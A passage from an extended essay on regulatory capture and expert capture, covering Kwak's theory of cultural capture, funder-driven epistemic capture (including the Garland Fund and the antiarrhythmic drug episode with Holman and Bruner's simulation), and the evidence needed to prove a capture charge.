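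Kwak illustrates this with an incident from 2010, when the team setting up the new bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive from another office introduced himself to a man he took for a member of the team. The man, who worked for the bank's existing regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Regulators typically station examiners on site at large banks, and this one apparently felt he belonged with the bank rather than with the visitors from Washington. But this is a single remark, and he may only have meant that he worked in the building.

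### Status

People treat someone better when they think that person is important, even if the importance is made up. Kwak describes an experiment in which the economists Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel gave participants a trivia quiz and then named some of them "stars". The participants thought the stars had done well in the quiz, but the choice was effectively random. All of them then played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The stars got higher offers. Kwak admits that people may have thought good quiz players deserved more or were more likely to reject a low offer, but even then, supposed success at trivia was influencing an unrelated decision.

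Another experiment is more relevant to his argument because it is about imitation. Cagri Kumru and Lise Vesterlund found that low-status participants tended to copy high-status ones who gave to charity first, and that high-status participants were less likely to copy low-status ones who did so. If regulators behave similarly, they will pick up ideas from people they look up to.

Before the financial crisis, regulators had many reasons to look up to bankers. Bankers were extremely rich, and the press treated finance as the engine of the economy. At the peak, 40 percent of the Princeton students who went straight into work after graduating went into finance. Finance had also become a branch of applied mathematics, and several Nobel Prize winners were among the supporters of efficient markets and financial innovation. Regulators deciding how much capital a bank should hold had to choose between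 old rules and new statistical models. Everyone knew the old rules were wrong, since they treated every mortgage, for example, as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan. Regulators might not understand the new models, but famous economists recommended them.

Choosing the models may have been rational. Kwak accepts that academics' support can be a good sign that a theory is correct, and an official who can't check the mathematics has to rely on somebody. Status is therefore an awkward basis for accusing anyone of capture, since governments consult experts because they want to defer to people who know more. The critic has to show that the regulator deferred to something irrelevant, like a banker's salary.

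### Relationships

In November 2009 the US Treasury invited some bloggers to meet senior officials. One blogger, Steve Randy Waldman, wrote afterwards that he left more sympathetic to the officials than he had arrived: "In other words, I have been corrupted, a little." Kwak, who went to a similar meeting a few months later, notes that the only material benefit was cookies.

Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Trust*, tested how acquaintance affected trust among 196 Harvard undergraduates. The students met in pairs and then separated. One student could send the other up to $15. The experimenters doubled the amount sent, and the recipient decided how much to give back. Pairs generally sent and returned more money the more friends they had in common and the longer they had known each other. But the experimenters didn't control who was friends with whom, so people who trust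 each other more may already have had more friends in common. Students also returned less to partners of a different race or nationality, and this effect was stronger than that of social ties.

Kwak's other main example comes from real workplaces. *Peers at Work* (Mas and Moretti, 2006) analysed two years of scanner data from a supermarket chain, covering 394 cashiers in six stores according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Speedy Spillovers* (2009). When the average speed of the other cashiers on a shift rose by 10 percent, a cashier worked 1.7 percent harder. Faster colleagues might have inspired the others, or the others might not have wanted to look lazy in front of them. The layout of the registers helped to decide between these explanations. According to the abstract of the published version, cashiers responded to fast colleagues who could see them and not to those who couldn't, which suggests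 the second explanation. They also responded more to people they often worked with.

Regulators can also be influenced by wanting the respect of the bank staff they meet every week. Consumer groups could in principle benefit from this as much as banks do, but they rarely have enough staff to meet regulators as often. In early 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the US derivatives regulator, said that probably more than 90 percent of 475 meetings held over five months were with large institutions or corporations. Relationships can also begin long before the job. In Lake Charles, Louisiana, a government employee said that almost all the offshore oil inspectors had worked for oil companies on the platforms they now inspected and had grown up in the same towns as the companies' staff.

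### What regulators wrote and said

The experiments make it plausible that these pressures exist, but students sharing tokens are in a very different situation from officials writing capital rules. Records of how regulators talked to each other are more relevant evidence.

Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, thinks he has found a "smoking gun" in the SEC's investigation of Goldman Sachs over a mortgage security called ABACUS. James Kidney, a veteran SEC lawyer, wanted to go after the bank's senior executives, but other officials opposed him. In an email, the head of the team that investigated such securities had called defendants in securities cases "good people who have done one bad thing". Kidney warned his colleagues against adopting the outlook of the people they were investigating. Kwak believes that some of them wanted to feel like part of the club, whether or not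 they wanted jobs on Wall Street. He says he can't judge whether the SEC could have won the case Kidney wanted to bring, and some prosecutors are lenient with all sorts of defendants.

Similar evidence comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In 2009 it asked David Beim of Columbia University to examine how it supervised banks, and he reported that a number of people at the New York Fed thought supervisors showed "excessive deference". Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed later fired, secretly recorded a supervisor trying to change her view that Goldman Sachs had no policy on conflicts of interest. The report and recordings are good evidence of deference, but they don't show whether it came from admiration, friendship, caution about a legal fight or orders from above.

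### Cognitive, social, information and deep capture

Several writers already had similar ideas under other names. The economist Willem Buiter used "cognitive regulatory capture" for officials' absorption of an industry's aims and view of reality "as if by osmosis". This term describes the result, which Kwak proposed his three mechanisms to explain. Steven Davidoff's "social capture" refers more narrowly to how regulators' social networks affect their worldview.

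The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for a different process. US agencies have to consider everything submitted to them, so an industry can overwhelm them with complicated material. This could happen even to a regulator who dislikes the industry. Jon Hanson and David Yosifon's "deep capture" is the broadest of these ideas, because it applies to society in general. If the public and its politicians have also absorbed the industry's outlook, a regulator may share it without having met anyone from the industry.

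### Capture or plain ideology?

Kwak accepts that in most cases it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture was the deciding factor. When some readers asked how he could prove that it happens, he wrote, "I completely concede the identification problem." A banking regulator always has several reasons for a decision, and researchers can't change one influence and hold the rest constant as they could in a laboratory.

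Another explanation for regulators' behaviour, besides cultural capture, is that they believed in free markets. In a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak recalls that the hard part of writing the paper was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology". His *Incentives and Ideology* (2014) makes a good case for ideology, describing a belief in lightly regulated finance that regulators shared with the presidents who appointed them and with much of Congress. In 1999 the Senate voted 90 to 8, and the House of Representatives 362 to 57, to let commercial and investment banks combine. Many of the officials appointed by presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards had favoured deregulation long before they came to Washington, so working alongside bankers there can't be what convinced them.

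Kwak replies that ideology has to come from somewhere, and that the banks spent heavily on spreading theirs through research, public relations and lobbying. That is surely part of the explanation, but it relies on money and argument and doesn't require identity, status or friendship. His better reply is that cultural capture "lent a helping hand" to ideas that were spreading anyway. This is believable, but it is a much weaker claim than the word "capture" suggests.

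Shared identity, status and networks are also permanent features of human life, so they can't by themselves explain why regulation loosened when it did. Kwak says that their influence grew as finance became more complex, lobbying increased and the gap between bankers' and officials' pay widened. This makes the theory more testable, because cultural capture should then be strongest where an industry is admired and technical and its staff resemble its regulators. It should also weaken when the industry loses prestige.

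The financial crisis badly damaged bankers' reputation, so its aftermath can help test whether their prestige had shaped policymakers' beliefs. Kwak told ProMarket that he suspected cultural capture had become a little less common since the crisis and that banks had gone back to buying political support. Yet in *Incentives and Ideology* he observed that belief in lightly regulated finance had survived the crisis "surprisingly intact" among Washington policymakers. If that belief had depended on bankers' prestige, it should have weakened more. Kwak could answer that beliefs acquired through cultural capture are "sticky", since people don't know where they got them and so can't easily reconsider them. But a critic can't count both the weakening of the belief and its survival as evidence for cultural capture.

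Even so, the idea of cultural capture has some practical use. Kwak argues that governments that guard only against bribes and job offers will miss other ways of influencing officials. He suggests longer bans on lobbying one's former agency, outside reviews of an agency's evidence, and official devil's advocates to argue against the prevailing view. Agencies could try these without first proving what any official was thinking. He doesn't want to keep regulators and companies apart altogether, because close contact also helps regulators learn what companies are doing.

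### When a shared outlook is normal

Kwak's theory is also difficult to apply to experts, because a shared outlook is part of what makes them an epistemic community in Haas's sense. They have often studied in the same places, admire the same leading figures and meet at the same conferences, so all three of Kwak's mechanisms operate in any healthy scientific field. Critics who allege cultural capture must also claim that the experts got their shared outlook from the people they are supposed to oversee or assess, or that they keep it despite contrary evidence.

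The evidence is mixed on whether bank regulators got their outlook from the banks. Banks certainly promoted the idea that financial markets work best when left alone, but academic economists had given it much of its intellectual support. Regulators who learned the idea at university and later met bankers who agreed with it did not obviously get it from the bankers. To show that they did, a critic would want to compare what the same regulators believed before and after they started working closely with the industry.

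The evidence that regulators ignored warnings is stronger. The economist Robert Shiller had published research showing that markets are not always efficient and that housing bubbles can occur. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, one of the world's leading finance scholars, argued at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that deregulation was making the financial system less stable. The Fed's vice chair and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, strongly criticised him, and the Fed didn't change course. Rajan's standing evidently didn't help him much, which counts slightly against the claim that officials follow high-status people. Still, reasonable people could reject his argument about risk before the crash, though the same belief is harder to defend after 2008.

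The charge of cultural capture is most convincing when a critic can show both that the experts took a belief from the industry and that they kept it after the evidence went against it. Neither point is enough alone, because regulators can learn true things from an industry, which often knows its own business best, and experts can be stubborn without outside influence.

Kwak's theory also allows for capture by groups other than an industry. Officials can identify with, admire and be friends with campaigners as well as bankers. Kwak mentions that critics sometimes accuse the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of capture by environmental groups. He doesn't endorse the accusation, and refers readers to a rebuttal by the legal scholars Nicholas Bagley and Richard Revesz, who think agency staff care less about ideology than about their careers, good work and professional norms.

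In the interview with ProMarket, Kwak said of the EPA's sense of mission that "it's not really capture". This is understandable, since protecting the environment is the agency's job, whereas making banks profitable was never the job of bank regulators. But an EPA official might also trust campaigners too readily about how dangerous a chemical is, and a duty to protect the environment wouldn't make that belief correct. Kwak also says that people go to work at the EPA because they want to protect the environment. If so, they held their views before colleagues there could influence them, and explaining those views means looking at who applies for such jobs and who gets hired.

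## Epistemic capture by committed funders and movements

People who think a problem is serious are more likely to spend their careers studying it. To allege epistemic capture is to claim that someone controls this selection. Suppose a foundation is already sure that a new technology is very dangerous. It funds research on the danger, mostly by people who agree, and helps them train students, publish and find jobs. Ten years later, most experts on the technology say it is very dangerous. Governments take this as the independent judgement of a whole field, although the foundation had reached the conclusion before the field existed.

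A funder or movement can capture an expert community without profiting from its conclusions, and without anyone lying or even changing their mind. Critics say something like this happened in AI safety. Effective altruism's main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, made the field a priority in 2016, according to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*. Critics could ask whether the same has happened in foundation-funded work on nuclear weapons or public health.

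### Industry's epistemic ladder

Companies can shape knowledge too. Saltelli and colleagues describe an "epistemic ladder" with three rungs. On the lowest rung, lobbyists dispute the evidence or influence the methods that produce it, as in the arguments over how to test whether neonicotinoid insecticides harm bees. On the middle rung, they discredit or take over the institutions that review evidence. On the top rung, they try to change how people think about regulation in general. The example is the "innovation principle", under which officials would assess how any new rule affects innovation. A lobby group for fossil fuel, chemical and tobacco companies promoted it in Brussels.

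The Brussels Declaration of 2017, a statement about how scientists should advise governments, is an intermediate case. More than 300 people from 35 countries attended the events that led to it, including leaders of major scientific institutions. Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, found his name and photograph in the report on its preparation, and complained that industries "anathema to health" had contributed. Researchers later found that 20 of the 165 people it listed came from organisations linked to the tobacco or alcohol industries.

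The declaration argued that commercial conflicts of interest are fairly easy to deal with once declared, while ideological, personal and academic ones are "much harder to detect or deal with". This is close to the charge of epistemic capture. Tobacco companies have an obvious motive for wanting people to believe it, but it may still be true, since researchers can list company payments on a form and no form has a place for their convictions.

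It can be hard to tell whether a captor is motivated by financial interest or conviction. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, says that conservative interests have spent billions of dollars since the 1980s on influencing Americans' views of government, partly to make markets look legitimate and regulation look unnecessary. Presumably some of these donors stood to lose money from regulation, some believed in small government, and for many both were true.

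### How a funder could shape a field

The most direct way for funders to influence a field is to choose its questions. One well-documented example involves activists rather than researchers. In its early years the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the leading American civil rights organisation, considered lynching and mob violence the most urgent problem. By 1925 it was badly short of money and had no prospect of a big donor for that work. The Garland Fund, a foundation, then offered the largest donation the NAACP had ever received, but tied it to a campaign against segregated education.

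*The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) calls this "movement capture", meaning that the movement is what gets captured. It draws on the archives of the Fund and the NAACP, including almost thirty years of NAACP board minutes, and argues that the Fund was a principal cause of the NAACP's shift in focus from racial violence to education. The two organisations set up a joint committee to oversee the money, but its structure gave the Fund more influence.

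*The Radical Fund Behind Brown* (2025), a post about the legal historian John Fabian Witt's work on the Fund, disputes this kind of account. It calls it "facile" to see the school cases as a project of elite lawyers and philanthropists, and stresses their roots in the labour movement. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP in the 1920s, also sat on the Fund's board, so the leadership of the funder overlapped with that of the group it is said to have captured. Another post, *Ten Arguments in Radical Fund, Part I* (2025), mentions grants to Johnson and W. E. B. Du Bois for studies of Black education in the South. Black leaders evidently had their own interest in the subject, although the Fund was paying for that work too. The condition on the grant is still good evidence that money influenced the NAACP's agenda, but weaker evidence that the organisation would otherwise have kept its old one.

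Funders also select people, and can do so without planning to. *EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that when staff of the AI company Anthropic give their new wealth to organisations that assess AI companies, those that want to stop the company's work will get little, because donors who work together and know the same people will tend to like the same projects. "Nobody needs to make a phone call," the author writes. A commenter added that the selection starts earlier, with who goes to work at the company. The essay is a forecast, and its author accepts that the donors may disagree with each other or that governments and other foundations may provide enough money to dilute their influence.

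Career dependence affects people who are already in the field. In *Democratising Risk*, a researcher describes working with Luke Kemp to publish a critique of the study of existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). The two lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over the paper, including over whether funders in effective altruism would stop supporting them and their institutions. This shows that the fear of losing funding was real, but not that funders would have withdrawn it, and the fear did not prevent publication. But researchers who keep quiet because of such a fear never find out whether it was justified.

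A funder can also pay for the things that make a field look credible. Birhane and colleagues describe technology companies doing this through PhD programmes, joint appointments that let academics draw a company salary, sponsorship of leading conferences and funding for journalism. A foundation with a fixed belief could use the same methods. If one donor pays for the fellowship that trained a researcher, the journal that published her and the news outlet that reported her findings, a reader may think that three independent bodies have vouched for her work.

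*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) traced funding through the acknowledgements in AI papers and found that work funded by big technology companies was cited more and was more insular in its citations. However, companies may pick better researchers, so the funding may not explain all of the extra citations.

A field can also become uniform without a committed funder. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) warns that ordinary competitive grants may favour cronies or safe ideas, and that a community that depends on such grants could develop blind spots. So a critic who finds that everyone in a field agrees still has to find out whether someone with a fixed belief chose them.

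### The heart drugs

Selection by funders has probably caused a great many deaths. In the late 1970s, cardiologists knew that an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, came before most heart attacks, and some thought that suppressing it with drugs would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who first proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether those patients died.

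*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Winkle, who were more enthusiastic. They judged a drug by whether it suppressed the arrhythmia, which took days or weeks to find out. A study of survival took years and cost far more, so drug companies preferred to work with Morganroth and Winkle. When manufacturers held a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, they had Morganroth chair it. One speaker said that measuring deaths would be "unreasonably expensive". Researchers who disagreed attended, but none gave a talk.

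The companies kept funding studies that measured suppression, and by the mid-1980s even researchers without industry money were using the method. Morganroth and others who shared his views published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously. The companies then cancelled his contracts.

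In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth had recommended the same methods before he worked with the companies, so he could honestly say that their money hadn't changed his mind. Several researchers with industry funding helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies biased cardiology without needing to corrupt anyone, by changing who had the resources to become influential.

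### A model with incorruptible researchers

To address the possible objection that the money must have influenced the researchers unconsciously, Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which this can't happen. Its 20 researchers choose between giving patients the drug and giving them nothing. The true success rate is 45 percent with the drug and 50 percent without it.

The researchers don't all measure success in the same way, so each has a personal success rate for each option. The model draws these rates at random from normal distributions centred on the true ones. If the spread is wide, some researchers will have a method that makes the drug look better than no treatment, although they apply it honestly. The model then repeats three steps:

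1. Each researcher tests whichever option they currently think is better. Before any funding, they run between 50 and 100 trials per round.
2. They update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
3. With a probability of 2 percent, one researcher leaves and a newcomer arrives. The newcomer's beliefs are random, but they learn their method from somebody already in the field.

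Productive researchers train more people. If E<sub>k</sub> is the number of trials that researcher k runs per round, the chance that newcomer j learns k's method is

E<sub>k</sub> / Σ<sub>n≠j</sub> E<sub>n</sub>

where the sum covers everyone except the newcomer.

A drug company now enters the model. It pays for F extra trials per round for any researcher whose method puts the drug's success rate above 48 percent, which is more than three percentage points over the true rate. The money doesn't affect what these researchers believe or how they measure success. But if F is 100, a researcher who would have run 75 trials runs 175, so colleagues see far more of their results. The funded researcher is also 2.3 times as likely to train the next newcomer as an unfunded researcher who runs 75.

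In the simulations, the more the company paid, the fewer researchers ended up choosing the better option. When everyone used the same method, the company had nobody to favour, so its money couldn't bias the group. Variety in methods was also harmful without the company. In many runs with a moderate spread of methods, everyone settled on the drug, which was the worse option.

Public funding made things worse if the funder judged merit by the number of trials a researcher ran. Suppose a government agency supports anyone who runs more than 75 trials per round. A researcher who runs 60 alone and another 20 with the company's money qualifies, while a colleague who runs 70 without funding doesn't. When the agency ignored trials that the company had paid for, its grants helped the group find the better option. In reality, many of the researchers whom drug companies funded also had grants from the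 US National Institutes of Health.

An important weakness of the model is that the researchers in it take each other's results at face value and never question each other's methods. Real cardiologists argued about methods from the start and eventually ran the trial that settled the matter. So the model shows that selection alone can mislead an honest community, but not how often this happens. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) supports the general point with other models, in which selection shapes a scientific community independently of its members' choices.

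Selection is harder to detect than ordinary propaganda. In the model in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), a propagandist runs the same experiments as everyone else but leaves some results unpublished. An investigator could in principle find those results, whereas in Holman and Bruner's model nothing is hidden.

Holman and Bruner wrote about industry, but their model does not depend on the company's motive for funding researchers. A foundation that sincerely believed in the drug and funded the same researchers would have the same effect. This is why the model matters for epistemic capture, where the funder is usually sincere.

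### One hundred researchers

The same effect can occur with opinions instead of trials. In a hypothetical field, 100 researchers study how likely some technology is to cause a disaster. They fall into five groups of 20, whose estimates are 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent, so the average is 17.2 percent. A foundation that takes the danger seriously funds only the two groups with the highest estimates, and the other 60 researchers move to other work. The average among those still working is now 35 percent, about double the original, though none of the researchers has changed their mind or learned anything new.

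The average estimate in published papers can rise even if all 100 researchers stay. If those in the top two groups can now write three papers for every one the others write, the average across the papers is about 25 percent. A government adviser who reads the literature will think the danger is greater than the researchers as a whole do.

The foundation might object that the sceptics would have left anyway. Somebody who puts the risk at 1 percent may well prefer to study something else, and if all 60 left for that reason, the average would still be 35. To tell the two cases apart, a critic needs to know who applied for money and who was turned down.

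### Hard cases

The example leaves out whether the foundation was right. If the true risk is 35 percent, its grants made the experts more accurate. Something similar may be true of the Garland Fund. Witt (2020) explains in *The Radicals' Fund* that the Fund helped start the litigation that led a quarter of a century later to *Brown v. Board of Education*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that state-imposed school segregation was unconstitutional. Many people would say the Fund chose well, although *Garland's Million, or the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* notes that American schools have been growing more segregated for decades.

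Being right is a good defence of a funder's judgement, but it doesn't answer the charge of capture. If a field reached the right answer only because its funder selected for it, the same process would have produced that answer even if it were wrong. A government then learns little more from the agreement of 100 experts than it would from the funder's opinion. The government should know that it is relying on the funder's opinion, even if that opinion is excellent.

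Some funders pay their critics. This is evidence against capture, but its strength depends on how much power the funder has over the critic and on what happens after the criticism. Birhane and colleagues published their attack on big technology companies at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing that, by their own account, those companies sponsor. Sponsorship clearly didn't silence them, but a conference sponsor has less power over a researcher than somebody who pays her salary. Winkle had industry money when he discovered the side effects, and lost it afterwards. A funder has a much better defence if it supports people who reject its main conclusion, and renews their grants when they go on rejecting it, than if it funds disagreements over details.

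A neglected field may have only one possible funder. *The Price of Civil Rights* argues that funders have most influence when an organisation is young, when it is in financial trouble or when few others will pay. This makes capture most likely where a donor's money does the most good. The charge is also harder to assess there, because if nobody would have studied the subject without the donor, there was no earlier balance of opinion to disturb, though a critic can still ask whom the donor turned away. The problem may be smaller in established fields. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* cites a British study which found that most of the country's most influential health scientists had no money from its three largest public and charitable funders.

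*Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes a body that would search public information for signs that AI systems were escaping human control. It recommends that philanthropists provide most of the money so that the body doesn't depend on the companies it watches. But it admits that donors to AI safety are "not ideologically neutral" and could influence what the body looks for and how it presents its findings. Protecting experts from industry capture can therefore make them more vulnerable to epistemic capture, unless they find several donors who disagree with each other.

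The last hard case is a movement that wins people over by argument. Saltelli and colleagues, writing about cultural capture, quote the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's remark that regulators may come to see the world as firms do "because they have been convinced". If being convinced counted as capture, every successful scientific theory would have captured its field. A movement with good arguments ought to gain followers, and some of them will naturally later take jobs that it pays for.

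In practice, though, the influence of argument is hard to separate from that of money. A student on a paid summer fellowship where every speaker holds the same view may be persuaded by good reasons and never hear the equally good reasons on the other side. The reply that people were persuaded by argument is convincing when they heard the best objections and had nothing to lose by remaining unconvinced. It is more convincing if people the movement never paid also came to agree.

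### Patronage

Most research has a patron who cares about the subject, and there would be much less research otherwise. *EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose* suggests that patronage becomes capture when the money weakens researchers' ability to produce findings that threaten the funder's interests, even if they have no such findings now. It compares this to a drug company that pays for the institute evaluating its drugs, which is a bad arrangement even if the drugs are good and the researchers are honest.

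This is a sensible rule for designing institutions, but it is too broad as a definition. Almost any organisation with one large donor would count as captured, whatever it published. It seems better to call that a risk of capture, and to use "capture" only for cases where the funder's belief has changed what the field studies or concludes.

A patron chooses what researchers study but accepts what they find. For example, a foundation might pay for malaria research because it thinks malaria is important, and have high hopes for a particular vaccine. If it keeps funding researchers who find that the vaccine doesn't work, it is a patron. If it funds only researchers who expect the vaccine to work, and the field has no other source of money, it has captured the field, even if it never asked anyone to change a result.

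The distinction can be difficult to apply, as the heart drugs show, because a funder may think it is only choosing a good method when the method largely determines the answer. The drug companies could have sincerely believed that suppressing arrhythmias was the right thing to measure. Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture requires intent, and a critic who drops that requirement for funders can no longer treat capture as proof of bad faith.

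Openness also matters. A religious college that publishes theology, or a think tank that tells readers its donors want lower taxes, misleads nobody about where it stands, so readers can allow for the selection themselves. They can't when a field's experts appear to have reached the same view independently and few outsiders know that one donor paid for most of them.

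## What would prove a capture charge, and what it would show

If neighbours heard a man arguing bitterly with his son a few days before somebody murdered him, detectives would want to question the son, but the argument alone wouldn't convict him. Carpenter and Moss make this comparison because they think people convict regulators on evidence of about that quality. Their definition of capture, a repeated shift away from the public interest that the industry brings about on purpose, requires a critic to show three things:

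1. A defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one definite enough that somebody could show it to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest.
3. Intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The first requirement is difficult to apply because people disagree about what the public interest is. Some would look at what elected majorities repeatedly vote for, and others would add up costs and benefits. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the intent of laws that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. One advantage is that courts already check agencies' decisions against that intent. But it doesn't help when the industry influenced the law itself, since an agency can then serve the industry by doing what Congress told it to.

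Critics most often leave out the third requirement and offer a motive instead. Carpenter and Moss quote a character created by the crime novelist P. D. James: "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive."

### Why finding a winner proves little

Stigler wrote that a law's announced goals might be a pretence, so "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects." Carpenter and Moss blame this rule for much of the bad research that followed. The problem, which the economist Roger Noll had already identified, is that every regulation redistributes income. Anyone who looks for a winner will therefore find one, and usually an organisation that represents the winner too.

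One of their examples is the American limits on cotton dust in workplaces. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms no longer asked for changes to the limits once they had complied. He presumed that the cost of complying now kept newcomers out. That may be right, but rules also survive through inertia, because the American political system makes any change difficult, or because the public likes them.

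Historical records sometimes contradict a charge of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies used for broadcasting, and later scholars treated this as a favour to existing stations, which wanted to keep out competitors. Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* summarises what David Moss and Jonathan Decker found when they went back to the records. Engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs didn't want to lose more frequencies. The broadcasters were divided, and some were the strongest supporters of a wider band.

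Even a documented lobbying campaign isn't enough to prove capture. Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, points out that nobody can observe the influence of lobbying, because nobody can observe what the regulator would have done without it. It can also be hard to say whether the industry gained. If lobbying cuts the cost of a rule from tens of billions of dollars to a few billion, the firms are better off than under the original proposal but worse off than with no rule. And if the original proposal would have cost far more than it was worth, the lobbying may also have helped the public.

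### Presuming capture

Wallach doubts that any case could meet Carpenter and Moss's standard without controversy. Carpenter and Moss say that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines out of the market for decades, probably comes closest, but that even there the proof of how far the industry caused this "remains elusive". The standard may be too strict if the best-known example of capture doesn't meet it.

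Shapiro, a legal scholar, argues that we should presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts the policies that the regulated companies favour. The agency or the companies would then have to show that the agency's choices were the best it could do for the public. Most American regulatory laws tell agencies to protect the public as far as is reasonable, given the costs and other considerations. We can generally expect companies to want the weakest rules they can get, so an agency that keeps choosing their preferred option probably isn't doing what Congress asked.

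The two approaches lead to different verdicts on the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 killed eleven workers and caused an enormous oil spill. Shapiro treats it as a clear case of capture because the oil industry largely drove the agency's decisions and the result was terrible. Christopher Carrigan, in Carpenter and Moss's book, accepts that some staff took bribes and gifts, but argues that voters and legislators also wanted more drilling, and that the agency was following its mandate when it hurried to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf of Mexico. Shapiro also says that Congress had told the agency both to promote drilling and to make it safe. He and Carrigan mostly agree about what happened, but differ over how much of it to blame on the companies.

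Shapiro's presumption seems a good way to decide which agencies to investigate, but it is less suitable for a final verdict, because an industry that keeps having the better argument would look the same under it as one that has captured the agency. It also works badly for experts, because a scientist's duty is to get the answer right, and the right answer will sometimes suit companies, whereas an agency's legal duty usually conflicts with what companies want.

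### Strong and weak capture

Critics often treat capture as something an agency either has or doesn't have. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, treat it as a matter of degree and set out the difference between strong and weak capture as a simple sum. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its ordinary costs, and C the harm that capture does by reducing the benefits or adding to the costs. Let η be the smallest net benefit that would make the regulation worth having, which is zero if any gain is enough. Capture is strong if

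B − K − C < η

and weak if the regulation is still worth having despite the capture.

Suppose a safety rule brings benefits of $100 million and costs $60 million, and η is zero. Capture that does $30 million of harm is weak, because the public still gains $10 million, but at $50 million of harm the public loses $10 million and the capture is strong. If the rule cost $95 million instead, $10 million of harm from capture would make it worse than no rule. Capture can therefore be strong even when the industry's influence is small, if the rule would be barely worthwhile without capture.

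Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. Engstrom is more sceptical still, and says in *Corralling Capture* (2013) that solid evidence for capture through material interests is hard to find. But he thinks researchers may have looked in the wrong place. Agencies have to announce new rules and invite comments, but they settle individual cases, or decide not to bring them, with much less scrutiny, so an industry might find it easier to influence those decisions.

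### The standard for experts

To prove that experts have been captured, a critic has to say what the experts would otherwise have studied or concluded, show that their actual work differs, and show that the captor did something to cause the difference. The best available comparison is usually with similar experts who don't face the same pressure.

*Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) makes this kind of comparison among economists. Since 2008 central banks have tried to stimulate economies through quantitative easing, which mostly means buying bonds on a huge scale. Economists who work for central banks have published much of the research on whether it works, so they are judging their employers' policy. The paper compares their findings with those of academics in 54 studies of the United States, Britain and the euro area.

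Central bank papers reported larger effects on output and inflation than academic papers did. All of the central bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, compared with half of the academic ones. The gap remained when Fabo and colleagues accounted for the type of model, looked only at published papers or gave more weight to papers with more citations.

They also found a possible channel. Central bank economists who reported larger effects on output later had better careers. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with a rise of about half a point on a six-point scale of seniority. At Germany's Bundesbank, whose leaders disliked quantitative easing, researchers found smaller effects on output than academics did, although the statistical evidence was weak. In a survey of 24 central banks, 38 percent said that management always reviewed research papers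 before release.

This is much better evidence than most critics offer, but it doesn't settle the matter. People who believe in government intervention may choose to work at central banks, and Fabo and colleagues have no direct evidence for or against this. Academics also have reasons to exaggerate, since journals prefer strong results. The gap shows that at least one group is wrong on average, but not which one.

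Experts with industry ties might also disagree with other experts because they know more. Zingales considered this explanation when he found that economists who had served on corporate boards were less likely to think chief executives were overpaid. In the survey, the board members reported no more confidence in their answers than the other economists did. This is some evidence that they didn't know more, though people can know more about a subject without feeling surer of their opinions.

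Each of the three charges needs different evidence:

| | What would support the charge | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Industry capture** | Experts' conclusions move towards the firms' interests after they take money or jobs, and differ from those of similar experts without such ties | Experts with and without ties agree, or those with ties often support measures that hurt the firms paying them |
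| **Cultural capture** | Experts adopt a belief after joining the industry's circles and keep it when the evidence turns against it | They held the belief before they met anyone from the industry, or give it up when the evidence changes |
| **Epistemic capture** | The funder rejects good researchers because of their conclusions, and the field's view differs from that of experts it never paid | The funder keeps supporting people who reject its main belief, and experts with other sources of money reach the same view |

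None of the evidence in the right-hand column is conclusive on its own. For example, experts may reject one of an industry's demands and accept the rest. But if a critic can't name any finding that would weaken the charge, the charge can't be tested.

Intent is a harder requirement to meet. Carpenter and Moss apply it to cultural capture as well, so a change in the intellectual climate counts only if firms deliberately brought it about for their own benefit. Few critics could prove that, and Kwak concedes that he can't isolate cultural capture from the other influences on regulators. Engstrom goes further and says that capture without material incentives "begins to resemble" the marketplace of ideas, in which some ideas win and others lose. A critic who drops the requirement of intent can still make a useful charge, but it would be about the experts' reliability rather than bad faith.

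### A captured expert can be right

Even if a critic proves a capture charge beyond doubt, it doesn't follow that what the experts said is false. Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. But the origin does matter when the main reason for believing the claim is that an expert said so, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

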